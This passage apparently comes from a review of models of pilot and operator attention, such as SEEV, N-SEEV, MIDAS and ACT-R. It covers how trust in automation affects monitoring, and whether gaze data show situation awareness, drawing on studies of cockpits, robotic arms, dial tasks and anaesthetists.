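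The modellers had expected red alerts to be noticed more often than amber ones, because they had given red a higher weight, and couldn't explain why they weren't. They also had no data to check these figures against. A miss rate of 18% for a red alert in the middle of the display seems high for a real cockpit, where serious warnings usually come with a sound. N-SEEV models only vision, so it can't account for the effect of the sound.

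Removing something from the display instead of adding it had the largest effect. The model missed 60% of these removals, even next to the attitude display, which agrees with laboratory evidence that people are worse at noticing disappearances than appearances. Some cockpit failures also remove something from the display. One event in the 747 study was the disappearance of the pointer that shows whether the aircraft is above or below its path to the runway.

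*Modeling the control of attention in visual workspaces* (Steelman, McCarley and Wickens, 2011) presents the later version of the model. Design guidelines for warnings emphasise salience, but Steelman and colleagues wanted to show that operators can miss even a salient alert, depending on what they are doing and what else is on the display. In an experiment on detecting alerts, the model predicted how miss rates and response times changed with how similar the alert's colour was to its surroundings, how far it was from the centre of attention, and how much other movement there was on the display.

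Movement elsewhere matters for automated displays because a mode label usually sits beside readings that change all the time, such as a moving altitude scale. A new label therefore competes for attention with routine changes, whereas it would be the only change against a still background.

The alert experiment was probably the one by Nikolic and colleagues, which Steelman-Allen lists in her dissertation among the tests of the model. If so, it was not a new test of noticing. But the dissertation adds two new experiments, in which participants steered through a tunnel display in the middle of the screen while watching for alerts at the side. Steelman-Allen varied the alerts' salience, frequency and distance from the centre, as well as the difficulty of the steering, and reports that the model could predict the results.

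She advises designers to place a critical alert that operators rarely expect close to the central display but away from anything else that moves. The position of an alert they expect often should depend on how quickly they have to respond. Failures of highly reliable automation are rare, so alerts for them belong in the first group.

### Forecasts for cockpits that didn't exist yet

This work was mainly meant to examine procedures that no pilot had flown. NextGen, the programme to modernise US airspace, planned to give pilots new displays and some of the air traffic controllers' work, and simulator trials with real pilots are slow and expensive. Gore and colleagues therefore ran N-SEEV with settings from the automated 747 cockpit. The table gives the predicted miss rate for a dull, unexpected event outside the window.

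| Situation | Predicted miss rate |
|---|---|
| Take-off | 14% |
| Approach | 44% |
| Approach while using an electronic flight bag | 51% |
| Pilot keeps clear of other aircraft, light traffic | 50% |
| The same, heavy traffic | 55% |
| The same, heavy traffic and cloud | 62% |
| The same, with an engine failure | 64% |
| The same, with an engine failure and a narrower field of view | 83% |

Using an electronic flight bag, a screen for charts and other documents, raised the predicted miss rate by 7 points, more than the roughly 3 points that chance could produce over 1,000 runs. In the rows where pilots keep clear of other aircraft themselves, they rely on a cockpit traffic display, and the event is an aircraft that the display doesn't show, for example because its transponder is off. If the pilots trust the display, they have little reason to look outside, and the model predicts that they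 will miss such an aircraft about half the time.

A proposed procedure for landing on closely spaced parallel runways had a similar effect inside the cockpit. The pilot has to watch the navigation display closely, so the model predicted that pilots would miss only 29% of events beside that display but 58% of those beside the engine display.

The 83% miss rate in the last row depends mostly on the assumption that the mental work of diagnosing an engine failure halves the pilot's field of view. That assumption added 19 points. Modelling the failure as a display that needed more looking added only 2, partly because the simulated pilot was hardly looking outside in cloud anyway. Gore and colleagues found the result plausible, but they chose the halving themselves and had no data on how much an engine failure narrows a pilot's attention.

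In the last row, the simulated pilot took an average of 2.5 seconds to notice an event, compared with 3.0 seconds in the row above. These averages leave out missed events. With a narrow field of view, the events the pilot notices are probably those that appeared close to where the eye was looking, so the eye reaches them quickly. A designer who compared only response times would conclude that the overloaded pilot was doing better.

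The forecasts are also for a single pilot, while airliners have two. If the two scanned independently, the chance that both missed an event would be the square of one pilot's miss rate, so 50% would become 25% and 83% would become 69%. Gore and colleagues point out that the two don't scan independently, because procedures give them different things to watch. A crew could do better than the squared rate if one pilot is responsible for looking outside, or worse if both are looking at the same failed engine.

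## How can a model let gaze change as trust and the system change?

SEEV gives the drone pilot's gauges the same share of gaze in the first minute of a flight as in the sixtieth, but real operators change over time. The students with the worst alarm in Onnasch's study looked at their gauges more in each block, and pilots who had already met one unexpected event outside the window missed fewer of the later ones. A modeller can imitate this by running SEEV twice, with different scores for before and after, but then the modeller has supplied the change. A model that explains the change needs a quantity that varies during the simulation and a rule for updating it.

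The system can change, such as when a pilot switches off the autopilot and takes over the steering, or the operator's trust in it can change while the system stays the same. Researchers have mostly tested their models on changes in the system.

### Looking when the estimate goes stale

For the 2015 doctoral thesis *Analyzing the effects of dynamic task allocation on human-automation system performance*, Johnson recorded the gaze of twelve people in a simulated lunar lander as they switched between an autopilot and two manual modes. Besides flying, they responded to a two-choice signal, which measured their workload, and called out the state of the vehicle, which measured their situation awareness. When they took over the steering in two axes, the share of gaze on the attitude indicator, which they needed for flying, rose by 14% (presumably percentage points), while the share on the instruments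 for the other two tasks fell by 5%.

Static SEEV can explain that result because the attitude indicator becomes relevant to one more task. But in Johnson's results, gaze on the attitude indicator also fell by up to 13% across switches that did not reassign the steering. The commanded pitch was changing by 9° a second early in the landing and had stopped changing by the end, so the pilots had fewer corrections to make and looked less. Static SEEV can't produce this drop with one expectancy score for the whole landing.

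Johnson's simulated operator keeps an estimate of each quantity, such as pitch, and steers by it. Looking at the instrument corrects the estimate, and between looks the operator becomes less certain of it. The model uses this uncertainty in place of SEEV's fixed expectancy score.

Suppose the operator can predict all but a tenth of the change in pitch, and looks again when the estimate might be off by 0.9°. While the pitch changes by 9° a second, that takes one second. When it changes by only 1° a second, it takes nine. The operator looks a ninth as often, and nobody has had to enter a new score. (These numbers are invented, apart from the 9°.)

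Senders's check-reading observers also grew less certain as time passed after each look, but they couldn't move the pointers. Johnson's model is closed-loop, which means that the operator's actions change the vehicle and therefore what the displays show at the next look. An operator who neglects the attitude indicator steers worse, and the needle then moves more.

The predicted shares of gaze differed from the recorded ones by 3.6% on average. This average error is more informative than a correlation, but it is about a quarter of the 14% shift that the model had to reproduce. Johnson compared the predictions of flying performance, workload and awareness with the data only qualitatively.

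The experiment was about who was steering, so it doesn't test changes in trust. But trust would fit easily into such a model. An operator who trusts the autopilot expects it to stay on course and remains confident for a long time without looking. After a failure, the operator would assume the vehicle can drift faster and look more often until convinced otherwise. The modeller would still need a rule for how quickly that assumption changes.

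### Tasks that start and stop

In NASA's MIDAS simulation, value changes because the simulated pilot's tasks begin and end. According to Gore and colleagues, the SEEV calculation includes every active task, and a task stays active until the modeller's script ends it. Suppose the drone pilot reaches the target and finishes navigating. In the version of the worked example that multiplies expectancy by value, the map's score falls to zero, while the camera image and the gauges keep their scores of 6 and 2. The gauges' share of gaze therefore rises from 14.3% to 25%.

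Expectancy can change too, but only from one situation to another, because the modeller rates it in advance for each. A simulated pilot whose alarm has just missed a failure will therefore go on trusting it, unless the modeller adds a situation such as "after the first miss" and picks a new rating for it. Because there are only four ratings, trust could fall only in large steps.

Gore, Hooey and colleagues, in *A Methodical Approach for Developing Valid Human Performance Models*, show how much work such a simulation takes. Their model of an airline crew landing a Boeing 777 at Dallas has more than 970 tasks, including those of the air traffic controllers. Eight airline pilots checked its 74 procedures and found 12 that needed to be removed, reordered or added.

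The finished model closely matched the pilot flying's percentage dwell times (r² = 0.96). These were averaged over three earlier studies, so the model had not been fitted to a single study. But the comparison covered only three areas of interest, and with three points even a correlation that high has a p-value of about .13. The match for workload (r² = 0.63) also rests on three points, one for each phase of flight.

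The test also can't show whether the simulated gaze moves to the right places when the pilot takes over from the autopilot. The simulated pilots disconnected the autopilot at 650 feet and landed by hand, the kind of switch that Johnson studied, but the researchers averaged the dwell times over the whole descent from 10,000 feet.

### A simulated pilot and a picture that may be wrong

Byrne and Kirlik simulated a pilot in more detail using ACT-R, a general computer model of human thinking that includes memory, vision and movement. They call SEEV a product model because it predicts how operators divide their gaze, and ACT-R a process model because it simulates the steps that lead to each look. They connected their simulated pilot to a commercial flight simulator, so the pilot's actions moved the aircraft and the aircraft's movement changed the instrument readings.

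They compared it with recordings of three human pilots approaching Santa Barbara in a simulator similar to a Boeing 757. On some approaches the cockpit had a synthetic vision display, a computer-drawn view of the terrain for use in fog. The pilots used it largely as an extra set of instruments rather than in place of the window, and the display changed how they divided their gaze even when they weren't using the window.

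The simulated pilot reproduced many of the broad changes that the display caused, and much of the variation in how often gaze moved between particular displays. Those movements are harder to reproduce than dwell times, since many different sequences of looks give the same dwell times. With three pilots, though, it is hard to tell whether the observed behavior is typical of pilots in general.

In some of the landings, the displayed terrain deliberately didn't match the real terrain. Byrne and Kirlik concluded from the literature that researchers building product and process models had paid little attention to displays that are only sometimes right. Theorists had mostly treated looking as a way to keep an accurate mental picture of the displays. But an operator wants to do well at the task, and a display is only evidence about what matters for that task.

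This was why they ran their dial experiment, in which some students learned to ignore bandwidth because it predicted alarms poorly. A model of trust should produce that sort of change from experience alone. In 2004 Byrne and Kirlik were still planning to build the finding into their simulated pilot.

### A robotic arm with the wrong coordinates

Wickens, Sebok and colleagues (2015) focused on complacency in *Using Modeling and Simulation to Predict Operator Performance and Automation-Induced Complacency*. They simulated a person operating a robotic arm in space and tested the simulation on people.

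In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk at NASA, Wickens (2021) describes the task, in which the operator uses three camera views to move a load past a hazard to a target. It is hard enough that astronauts need a lot of training for it. One group of participants steered by hand, a second steered by hand with an orange line showing the correct path, and a third supervised an autopilot that followed the line. They practised for several hours with automation that made no mistakes and then did six more trials without a failure.

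On the seventh trial the coordinates were wrong. The line led into a table, the autopilot followed it, and the warning that should have sounded near a hazard also failed. Participants who steered without a line were also given the wrong coordinates. Wickens and his colleagues counted how many people hit the table or entered the forbidden zone around the hazard. The autopilot gave the fastest and most accurate trials while it worked and the worst results when it failed. The line without the autopilot gave some of the benefit and did little harm on the seventh trial.

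SEEV determines where the simulated operator looks. Operators seldom look at displays at the edge that rarely change, even if they matter, so they can easily overlook a hazard that appears there. The program's user sets up a mission and gets predictions of where the operator looks, which cameras they choose and how they respond to a failure.

*MIDAS-FAST*, a poster about the software by Sebok, Wickens and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.97 between the predicted and observed probability of detecting automation failures. The poster doesn't give the number of conditions. If there were only three, one for each way of controlling the arm, the p-value would be about .16. With four it would be .03.

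Even a perfect correlation would not show that the model correctly describes how trust grows. Everyone met the failure on the same trial after the same practice, so a model that assigned each kind of automation a fixed level of complacency would do just as well as one in which complacency built up. Telling the two models apart would have required the automation to fail early for some participants and late for others. The failed hazard warning complicates this further, because some people may have been watching the line quite carefully and trusting the warning to catch what they missed.

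### Learning from the alarm's record

A modeller can let trust change in the drone example by replacing the alarm's miss rate with the pilot's running estimate of it. The simplest rule is to count:

estimated miss rate = (m + misses seen) / (n + failures seen)

The model represents the pilot's initial opinion of the alarm as n imaginary failures, m of which the alarm missed. This opinion matters less as real failures accumulate.

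Onnasch's students estimated their alarm's reliability after 32 failures, which allows a rough check of the rule. If they began by expecting the alarm to miss 40% of failures, and believed this about as firmly as if they had already seen eight failures (n = 8, m = 3.2), the rule gives 67%, 72%, 82% and 87% for the four alarms. The students' average estimates were 67%, 72%, 80% and 87%.

The fit is limited evidence for the model because two numbers were chosen to match four. It also assumes that the students noticed every miss, when they seem to have overlooked between 30% and 67% of them, depending on the alarm. If only the misses they noticed count, an opening opinion of four misses out of four gives 67%, 71%, 83% and 87%, which fits about as well. A mildly sceptical student who notices every miss and a very sceptical one who overlooks many would end up with the same ratings.

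Counting also makes trust slow to fall. An alternative gives recent events more weight, for example by moving the estimate a fifth of the way towards the latest outcome each time. The table applies both rules to the drone pilot, starting from an estimate of 40% and using the multiplying version of SEEV.

| Moment | Counting: estimated miss rate | Gauges' share of gaze | Recent events weighted: estimated miss rate | Gauges' share of gaze |
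|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first failure | 40% | 6.3% | 40% | 6.3% |
| After 10 announced failures | 18% | 2.9% | 4% | 0.7% |
| After 30 announced failures | 8% | 1.4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| The pilot sees the alarm miss one | 11% | 1.8% | 20% | 3.2% |
| After 10 more announced failures | 9% | 1.4% | 2% | 0.4% |

With counting, a miss after 30 good alerts hardly affects the pilot's gaze. With the other rule, trust collapses and then recovers within ten failures. The studies of unexpected events support a sudden change for events outside the window, but not for those on the instruments.

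The fourth row assumes that the pilot sees the miss, which is doubtful. A pilot who gives the gauges less than 0.1% of their gaze looks at them for less than 0.03 seconds of the 30 seconds in which a failure is visible, so they will almost certainly overlook it. Their trust then can't collapse, because they don't know that anything has happened. Somewhat similarly, Foroughi's participants who overlooked the one failure of a near-perfect system trusted it more afterwards.

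A system that reports overlooked failures breaks this circle. The drone simulation reported them with a red flash and a sound, but Onnasch's simulation didn't report them. An updating rule fitted to one kind of system may therefore predict poorly for the other, even if both alarms are equally reliable.

### Is the realism worth the extra parameters?

Strategic task overload management (STOM) shows how extra parameters can be adjusted after the fact. It applies factors similar to SEEV's to switching between whole tasks. In *Discrete task switching in overload*, Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria (2015) describe an overloaded operator who repeatedly chooses between continuing a task and switching to another. They pooled 25 estimates from earlier experiments and put the chance of continuing at about 60%. When people did switch, they chose the easier task 63% of the time. Priority, interest and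 salience should also make a task more attractive, but too few experiments had measured these effects to estimate their strength.

Wickens, Vieanne and colleagues then tested the model in *Visual attention allocation between robotic arm and environmental process control*. Their participants (the paper gives both 54 and 56) operated the robotic arm while managing a spacecraft's air supply. A decision aid helped them repair faults in the air supply on six trials and gave no advice on the seventh. Participants whose arm was on autopilot spent 73% of their time on the air supply display during the sixth repair and 83% during the seventh, when they had to work out the repair themselves.

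The model explained 96% of the variance in gaze across eight conditions, but only after the researchers made two changes in response to the data. They dropped priority, which made some versions fit worse. They also reversed the sign of difficulty, so that a hard task attracted attention instead of repelling it. With the original sign, the participants' ratings predict that they look at the air supply less when the arm is on autopilot, and even less when the decision aid disappears. Participants actually looked at it more in both cases.

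The reversal is plausible, because people may prefer to start on easy tasks but find it hard to leave difficult ones. However, a factor that works in either direction can fit almost any result unless its direction is fixed in advance. Participants also rated the task only once, at the end, so the difficulty of the seventh repair was an estimate from an earlier analysis.

Gore, Hooey and colleagues warn about the same problem in their work on the Dallas landing. A modeller can adjust parameters until the output fits, even if the simulated pilot does the tasks in the wrong order or thinks about them in the wrong way. Such a model will probably fail in a new cockpit. Their remedy is to have pilots check the inputs before anyone looks at the fit. This works for procedures, which pilots can describe, but would work less well for trust, because few operators could say how much one missed failure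 should change their estimate of an alarm's reliability.

Whether the additions are worthwhile depends on what the designer needs to know. Simulating every step adds little if the aim is to estimate the average share of gaze on a display, because static SEEV already does this reasonably well in cockpits and has far fewer parameters to adjust. Static SEEV is less useful for designing a handover from autopilot to pilot, because an average doesn't show how gaze changes during the handover. The extra complexity is best justified in Johnson's model, since its data included such handovers and its uncertainty term lets gaze change without a new score for each phase.

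No comparable test exists among these models for trust. A fairly simple experiment could distinguish the updating rules in the table. After 30 good alerts and one miss, the counting rule predicts that the pilot will look at the gauges for about 11 seconds of the next ten minutes, up from 8 before the miss. The rule that favours recent events predicts a jump from almost nothing to 19 seconds. An experimenter would need to make sure that every pilot learned of the miss, and to record their gaze for a few minutes before and after it.

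## Does looking at the raw data mean the operator has taken it in?

SEEV and the models built on it predict where an operator will look, but safety depends on what the operator knows. When a drone's fuel pump fails, an eye tracker records only whether the pilot looks at the gauges. The pilot also has to notice that a bar is in the red zone, understand what that means for the flight, and act on it.

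### Looks that tell the operator nothing

Mumaw and Billman illustrate the gap between looking at data and taking it in with the 747 study, in which a change of cruising altitude left the autopilot in a mode that wouldn't start the descent. Four of the 20 pilots made sure they had the right mode in time. Of the other 16, nine had looked at the label showing the wrong mode and done nothing about it. Not looking at the label can therefore explain at most seven of the 16 failures.

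The nine pilots may not have registered the letters, or they may have read them without knowing what that mode does. A clearer label would help in the first case and training in the second, but the gaze record is the same for both. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and didn't understand why, which suggests that a gap in training was at least part of the problem.

People can also look at an instrument while thinking about something else. Mumaw and Billman cite a study by Casner and Schooler, who found that pilots' minds sometimes wander while they monitor, although pilots seem able to prevent this when they expect a short, important period. Supervising reliable automation mostly consists of long, unimportant periods, so gaze records probably overstate monitoring the most during this work.

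Expectations affect what people see as well as where they look. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris, almost half of the viewers who were following one part of the action in a video failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. Similarly, a pilot who checks the flaps before take-off expects them to be extended and can fail to notice that they aren't.

SEEV treats expectancy only as a reason to look. A pilot who trusts the gauge alarm expects every reading to be normal, so the pilot may look less often and also notice less in each look. If trust halves both the number of looks and the chance that a look reveals a failure, the pilot's monitoring is about a quarter as effective, but an eye tracker records only the halved number of looks.

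Gaze records can also understate what the operator knows. Pilots notice some changes without looking directly at them, as students did with moving dial pointers. Mumaw and Billman's examples are a fast-moving altitude scale and the other pilot's larger movements. The pilot often then looks at whatever changed, but the eye tracker doesn't show what prompted the look.

### Two operators with the same percentage dwell time

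Percentage dwell time leaves out the timing of looks. Suppose two drone pilots without an alarm each spend 30 seconds of a ten-minute flight, or 5%, looking at the gauges. Pilot A looks for one second every 20 seconds, which leaves 19 seconds between looks. Pilot B looks for five seconds every 100 seconds, which leaves 95.

At 4:00 a bar enters the red zone, and the pilot has until 4:30 to report it. Pilot A last looked at 3:50 and looks again at 4:10, with 20 seconds to spare. Pilot B looked from 3:45 to 3:50 and doesn't look again until 5:25, almost a minute too late.

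The table shows how often each pilot would look in time if failures started at random moments. The middle row is for a simulated eye like SEEV's, which has a 5% chance of going to the gauges each second.

| | Pattern of looks | Percentage dwell time | Average gap between looks | Chance of a look during a 30-second failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | 1 second every 20 seconds | 5% | 19 s | 100% |
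| Simulated eye | 1 second at random moments | 5% | 19 s | 79% |
| Pilot B | 5 seconds every 100 seconds | 5% | 95 s | 35% |

A model that predicts a 5% share for the gauges matches pilot A, pilot B and the simulated eye exactly. The average gap between looks, or neglect latency, distinguishes pilot B from the others but not pilot A from the simulated eye, whose gaps vary a lot. An average gap can also hide bad timing, because the right rate of looking changes with the phase of flight. A pilot who checks the airspeed every five seconds in cruise and every 20 seconds on approach may have a good average and still miss a dangerous loss of speed.

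One drawback of pilot A's pattern is that one second is enough for only two to five fixations, so pilot A may not inspect all four bars in one look. According to Mumaw and Billman, a few studies suggest that short fixations are a sign of expertise, because skilled pilots need less time to read an instrument. Other researchers associate long fixations with deeper processing. The 747 pilots' short glances at the mode labels could therefore have been efficient or superficial.

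### Do clinicians who look where SEEV recommends know more?

Situation awareness means knowing what is going on. Researchers usually divide it into noticing things, understanding what they mean, and anticipating what will happen next. Wickens and colleagues proposed a model in which SEEV determines what the operator looks at, and a second part turns what the operator sees into a picture of the situation. If the model is right, people whose gaze is closer to the optimal pattern under SEEV should notice more.

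Grundgeiger, Hohm and colleagues (2021), in *The Validity of the SEEV Model as a Process Measure*, tested this with 30 junior and 31 senior anaesthetists at the University Hospital Würzburg. Each wore an eye tracker while anaesthetising a simulated patient, which took about eight minutes. In the final phase, the laryngoscopy, the anaesthetist uses a blade to see the throat and puts a breathing tube into the windpipe.

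During this phase the patient's heart rate dropped from 74 to 51 beats a minute, and the anaesthetic machine gave an alarm. Other changes didn't affect the patient's immediate safety, such as an operating light going off and the wall clock switching from an analogue to a digital display. About 10 to 15 seconds after the end, the anaesthetists answered 13 questions outside the room. Four were about what they had noticed of the patient's condition, seven were about their surroundings, and two were about the patient's current state and what they expected to happen next. An expert who didn't know their level of experience then judged from all the answers whether they had been aware of the patient's status overall.

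To produce the SEEV predictions, three experts scored four groups of areas in each phase: the patient, the monitoring equipment, the documents, and the medication and general equipment. They scored only expectancy and value, as in the prescriptive version of the model. Each anaesthetist's fit was the correlation between predicted and recorded percentage dwell times.

The model predicted gaze fairly well, with a correlation of 0.78 with average dwell times across the five phases and four areas (61% of the variance). But the anaesthetists' awareness was poor. They answered only about half of the questions correctly, the expert judged 16 of the 61 to be aware of the patient's status, and only 13 noticed the drop in heart rate. Experience made no significant difference to the model's fit or to awareness.

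The table shows how strongly noticing scores correlated with the fit and with two simpler measures of gaze. The correlations are based on people's ranks, and an asterisk marks p < .05.

| | Questions about the patient | Questions about the surroundings | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEEV fit, whole procedure | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.29* |
| SEEV fit, laryngoscopy | 0.26* | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Share of gaze on monitoring equipment, laryngoscopy | 0.26* | 0.35* | 0.34* |
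| Share of gaze on things the model leaves out, laryngoscopy | 0.09 | 0.38* | 0.42* |

Grundgeiger and colleagues conclude that SEEV fit can measure noticing but not deeper kinds of awareness. The anaesthetists whom the expert judged aware overall did not fit the model significantly better than the others, either over the whole procedure (0.731 against 0.718) or during the laryngoscopy (0.829 against 0.821).

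Even the conclusion about noticing goes further than the evidence supports. The two significant correlations with SEEV fit have p-values of .039 and .047, and neither would remain significant after correcting for the six correlations tested. They account for only about 9% and 7% of the variance in ranks. Similarly, in an earlier study of air traffic controllers, the share of time spent looking at a particular aircraft explained 7% of the variance in how much they noticed. The share of gaze on the monitoring equipment, which can be calculated without a model, predicted what the anaesthetists knew about the patient as well as SEEV fit did.

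A relationship was hard to find during the laryngoscopy, though, because the anaesthetists spent more than 90% of this phase looking at the patient and about 0.6% looking at the monitoring equipment. Their fits were therefore nearly all the same, between 0.80 and 0.89. There was also only one round of questions, while one recommendation is to use 30 to 60.

The bigger problem with using SEEV fit as a measure of awareness is that operators can fit the model well and still miss important changes. During the laryngoscopy the average fit was about 0.82, yet 48 of the 61 anaesthetists missed a large drop in heart rate. They may have been looking in the right place, because inserting the tube demands nearly all of a person's vision. If so, someone else has to watch the monitor, or it has to attract attention in another way. Grundgeiger and colleagues suggest both.

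The strongest correlation in the table belongs to gaze that the model doesn't count at all. People who looked around the room noticed more of what happened in it, which is hardly surprising, but a model built around the operator's main goals counts such looks as irrelevant. (Gaze on the monitoring equipment was also related to noticing the surroundings, which Grundgeiger and colleagues found hard to explain. That group of areas included a clock, and the changing clock was one of the things they asked about, so this may be part of the answer.)

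### Scoring each look against what was happening

An alternative is to judge each look by what the task required at that moment. Eisma's doctoral thesis, *Visual Attention in Human−Machine Interaction* (2021), does this with the 2018 dial experiment, scoring each student by the percentage of threshold crossings for which they looked at the right dial within half a second of the crossing. Pilot B in the example above would do badly on a score like this, and pilot A would do better.

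Students with higher scores caught many more crossings (r = 0.78). After each video, the screen went blank and the students drew where the pointers had been. This resembles the most common test of situation awareness, in which the researcher freezes a simulation and asks questions about it. The students drew the pointer on the correct side of the threshold 57.7% of the time, only slightly better than guessing, and their drawings were only weakly related to performance (r = 0.20).

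Eisma concludes that gaze, judged against the state of the task, is a better measure of situation awareness than the usual test, which freezes the screen. The thesis objects, among other things, that people forget details within seconds, and that operators don't try to remember what they can look up, so blanking the screen removes part of what they know. These objections also apply to the test of the anaesthetists, who had to recall a heart rate as a number after leaving the room. The researchers accepted answers within 10%, but someone who had heard the pulse slow down without putting a number on it could still have failed the question.

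The correlation of 0.78 comes from a task in which looking and succeeding are almost the same, since a student who sees a pointer cross the line only has to press a key. Eisma similarly criticizes studies that validate awareness tests against other tests of almost the same skill. The correlation was only 0.31 for individual crossings, and the thesis acknowledges that eye movements don't always reveal how well people perform, especially in more complex tasks. Computing the score also requires knowing which display matters at each moment, which is easy with six dials and much harder in a cockpit.

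The NASA study that tested the flight director on 19 first officers came closer to real work. In *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study*, Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues describe how the other pilot, a member of the research team, deliberately made mistakes for the first officer to catch. On one approach, he asked for a flap setting with a limit of 170 knots when the aircraft was flying at about 190. On another flight, air traffic control assigned a speed that made it nearly impossible to reach the next waypoint at the right altitude.

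Zaal and colleagues compared the gaze of pilots who met four of these challenges with that of pilots who didn't. The successful pilots seemed to look more at the display that mattered for each challenge, such as the navigation display, which showed their vertical path, for the altitude problem, and the main flight display, which showed their airspeed, for the flaps. The unsuccessful pilots divided their gaze in much the same way whatever the challenge, as a SEEV model with one set of scores for the whole descent would predict. The two groups differed much less clearly in the gaps between looks than in the share of gaze they gave each display.

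This comparison was exploratory. Only 17 pilots had usable gaze data, few pilots failed some of the challenges, and Zaal and colleagues ran no significance tests. The flap challenge also ended when the pilot moved the flap handle. Unsuccessful pilots moved it almost immediately, so their percentages describe a very short period. They may have moved the handle too early because they hadn't checked the airspeed, or they may have few recorded looks at it because they moved the handle so quickly.

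### Accepting wrong advice after seeing contrary data

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, gave 42 engineering students an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated life-support system. When the aid made its first wrong diagnosis, 18 of them followed it. Eleven of those 18 had opened every reading needed to show that the diagnosis was wrong. The readings stayed hidden until a student clicked on them, so the study recorded clicks, not gaze. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, but those who followed the wrong advice did not.

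Reduced scanning can therefore explain only seven of the 18 errors. It better explains errors when an alarm stays silent, because an operator who never looks at the gauges can't see the failure there. When an aid gives explicit advice, operators may look at the raw data without taking it in. A modeller who judged these students by how much information they had sampled would have found nothing wrong with most of those who made the error.

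Parasuraman and Manzey's account fits this better than SEEV does, because it attributes overreliance to a shift in attention, which can happen without the eyes moving. But that makes the account harder to test, because eye tracking can support it by showing that people look away but can't count against it by showing that they keep looking. In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues therefore stopped the simulation straight after each student's decision and asked which readings the student had checked and what those readings had shown. The results suggest that some people check too little, some look without taking in what they see, and others notice the contradiction and discount it.

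Gaze can still help to distinguish the causes of an error. In *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), participants guided a convoy with help from a software agent that suggested route changes. Some participants accepted bad suggestions when the agent gave no reasons, and others did when it gave very detailed ones. Judged by their errors alone, both would have seemed to trust the agent too much. But from their eye movements and performance, Wright and colleagues concluded that the participants without reasons were probably complacent, while those with the most detail were more likely overwhelmed.

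### Is a look at least necessary?

Someone who relies on gaze data can accept all this and reply that operators must look at a reading to take it in, even if looking may not be enough. If that were true, a prediction that operators will hardly look at a display would still be a reliable warning.

In the dial experiment, students pressed the spacebar for 61% of crossings when they looked at the dial within half a second of the crossing, and for 28% when they didn't. Looking helped a great deal, but for one in five of the crossings they caught, the students didn't look at the dial within that time. Some of these catches must be accidents, because the six dials together produced about one crossing a second, and a press meant for one dial could count for another. For others, the students may have seen the pointer in their peripheral vision, or looked a little earlier and predicted the crossing.

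The anaesthetists are harder to explain, because they answered about half of the questions about the patient correctly although they hardly looked at the monitoring equipment during the laryngoscopy. They looked at it for 0.6% of that phase, which is less than half a second if the phase lasted a minute. They could hear the alarm and the slowing pulse, and they had seen earlier readings. Someone who had just given the patient oxygen could also have guessed that the oxygen level was normal. This kind of knowledge is correct only until something changes, and when the heart rate did change, few of them knew.

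The claim that a look is necessary holds up better when limited to information that is silent, too fine for peripheral vision, and different from what the operator last saw. Mode labels meet all three conditions, and the drone's slowly moving bars nearly do. Under these conditions, operators can detect by eye no more than the share of failures for which they look in time. Pilot B could detect at most 35% of failures without an alarm, and fewer if the pilot sometimes looked without taking in the information.

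The opposite inference, that an operator who looks often will detect failures well, is much weaker. For example, the drone pilots with the miss-prone alarm looked at the raw data more but didn't catch more failures.

Mumaw and Billman recommend combining gaze with other evidence, such as what pilots call out, what they know about the automation's modes, and above all whether they take the right action. They suggest that the right action may be the gold standard, because it shows that the pilot got all the way from looking to responding. With an alarm, however, a pilot can take the right action by following the alarm, without understanding the gauges or even looking at them. The action is good evidence of awareness only when the alarm is wrong or silent, and researchers have few such cases to study when the alarm is reliable.
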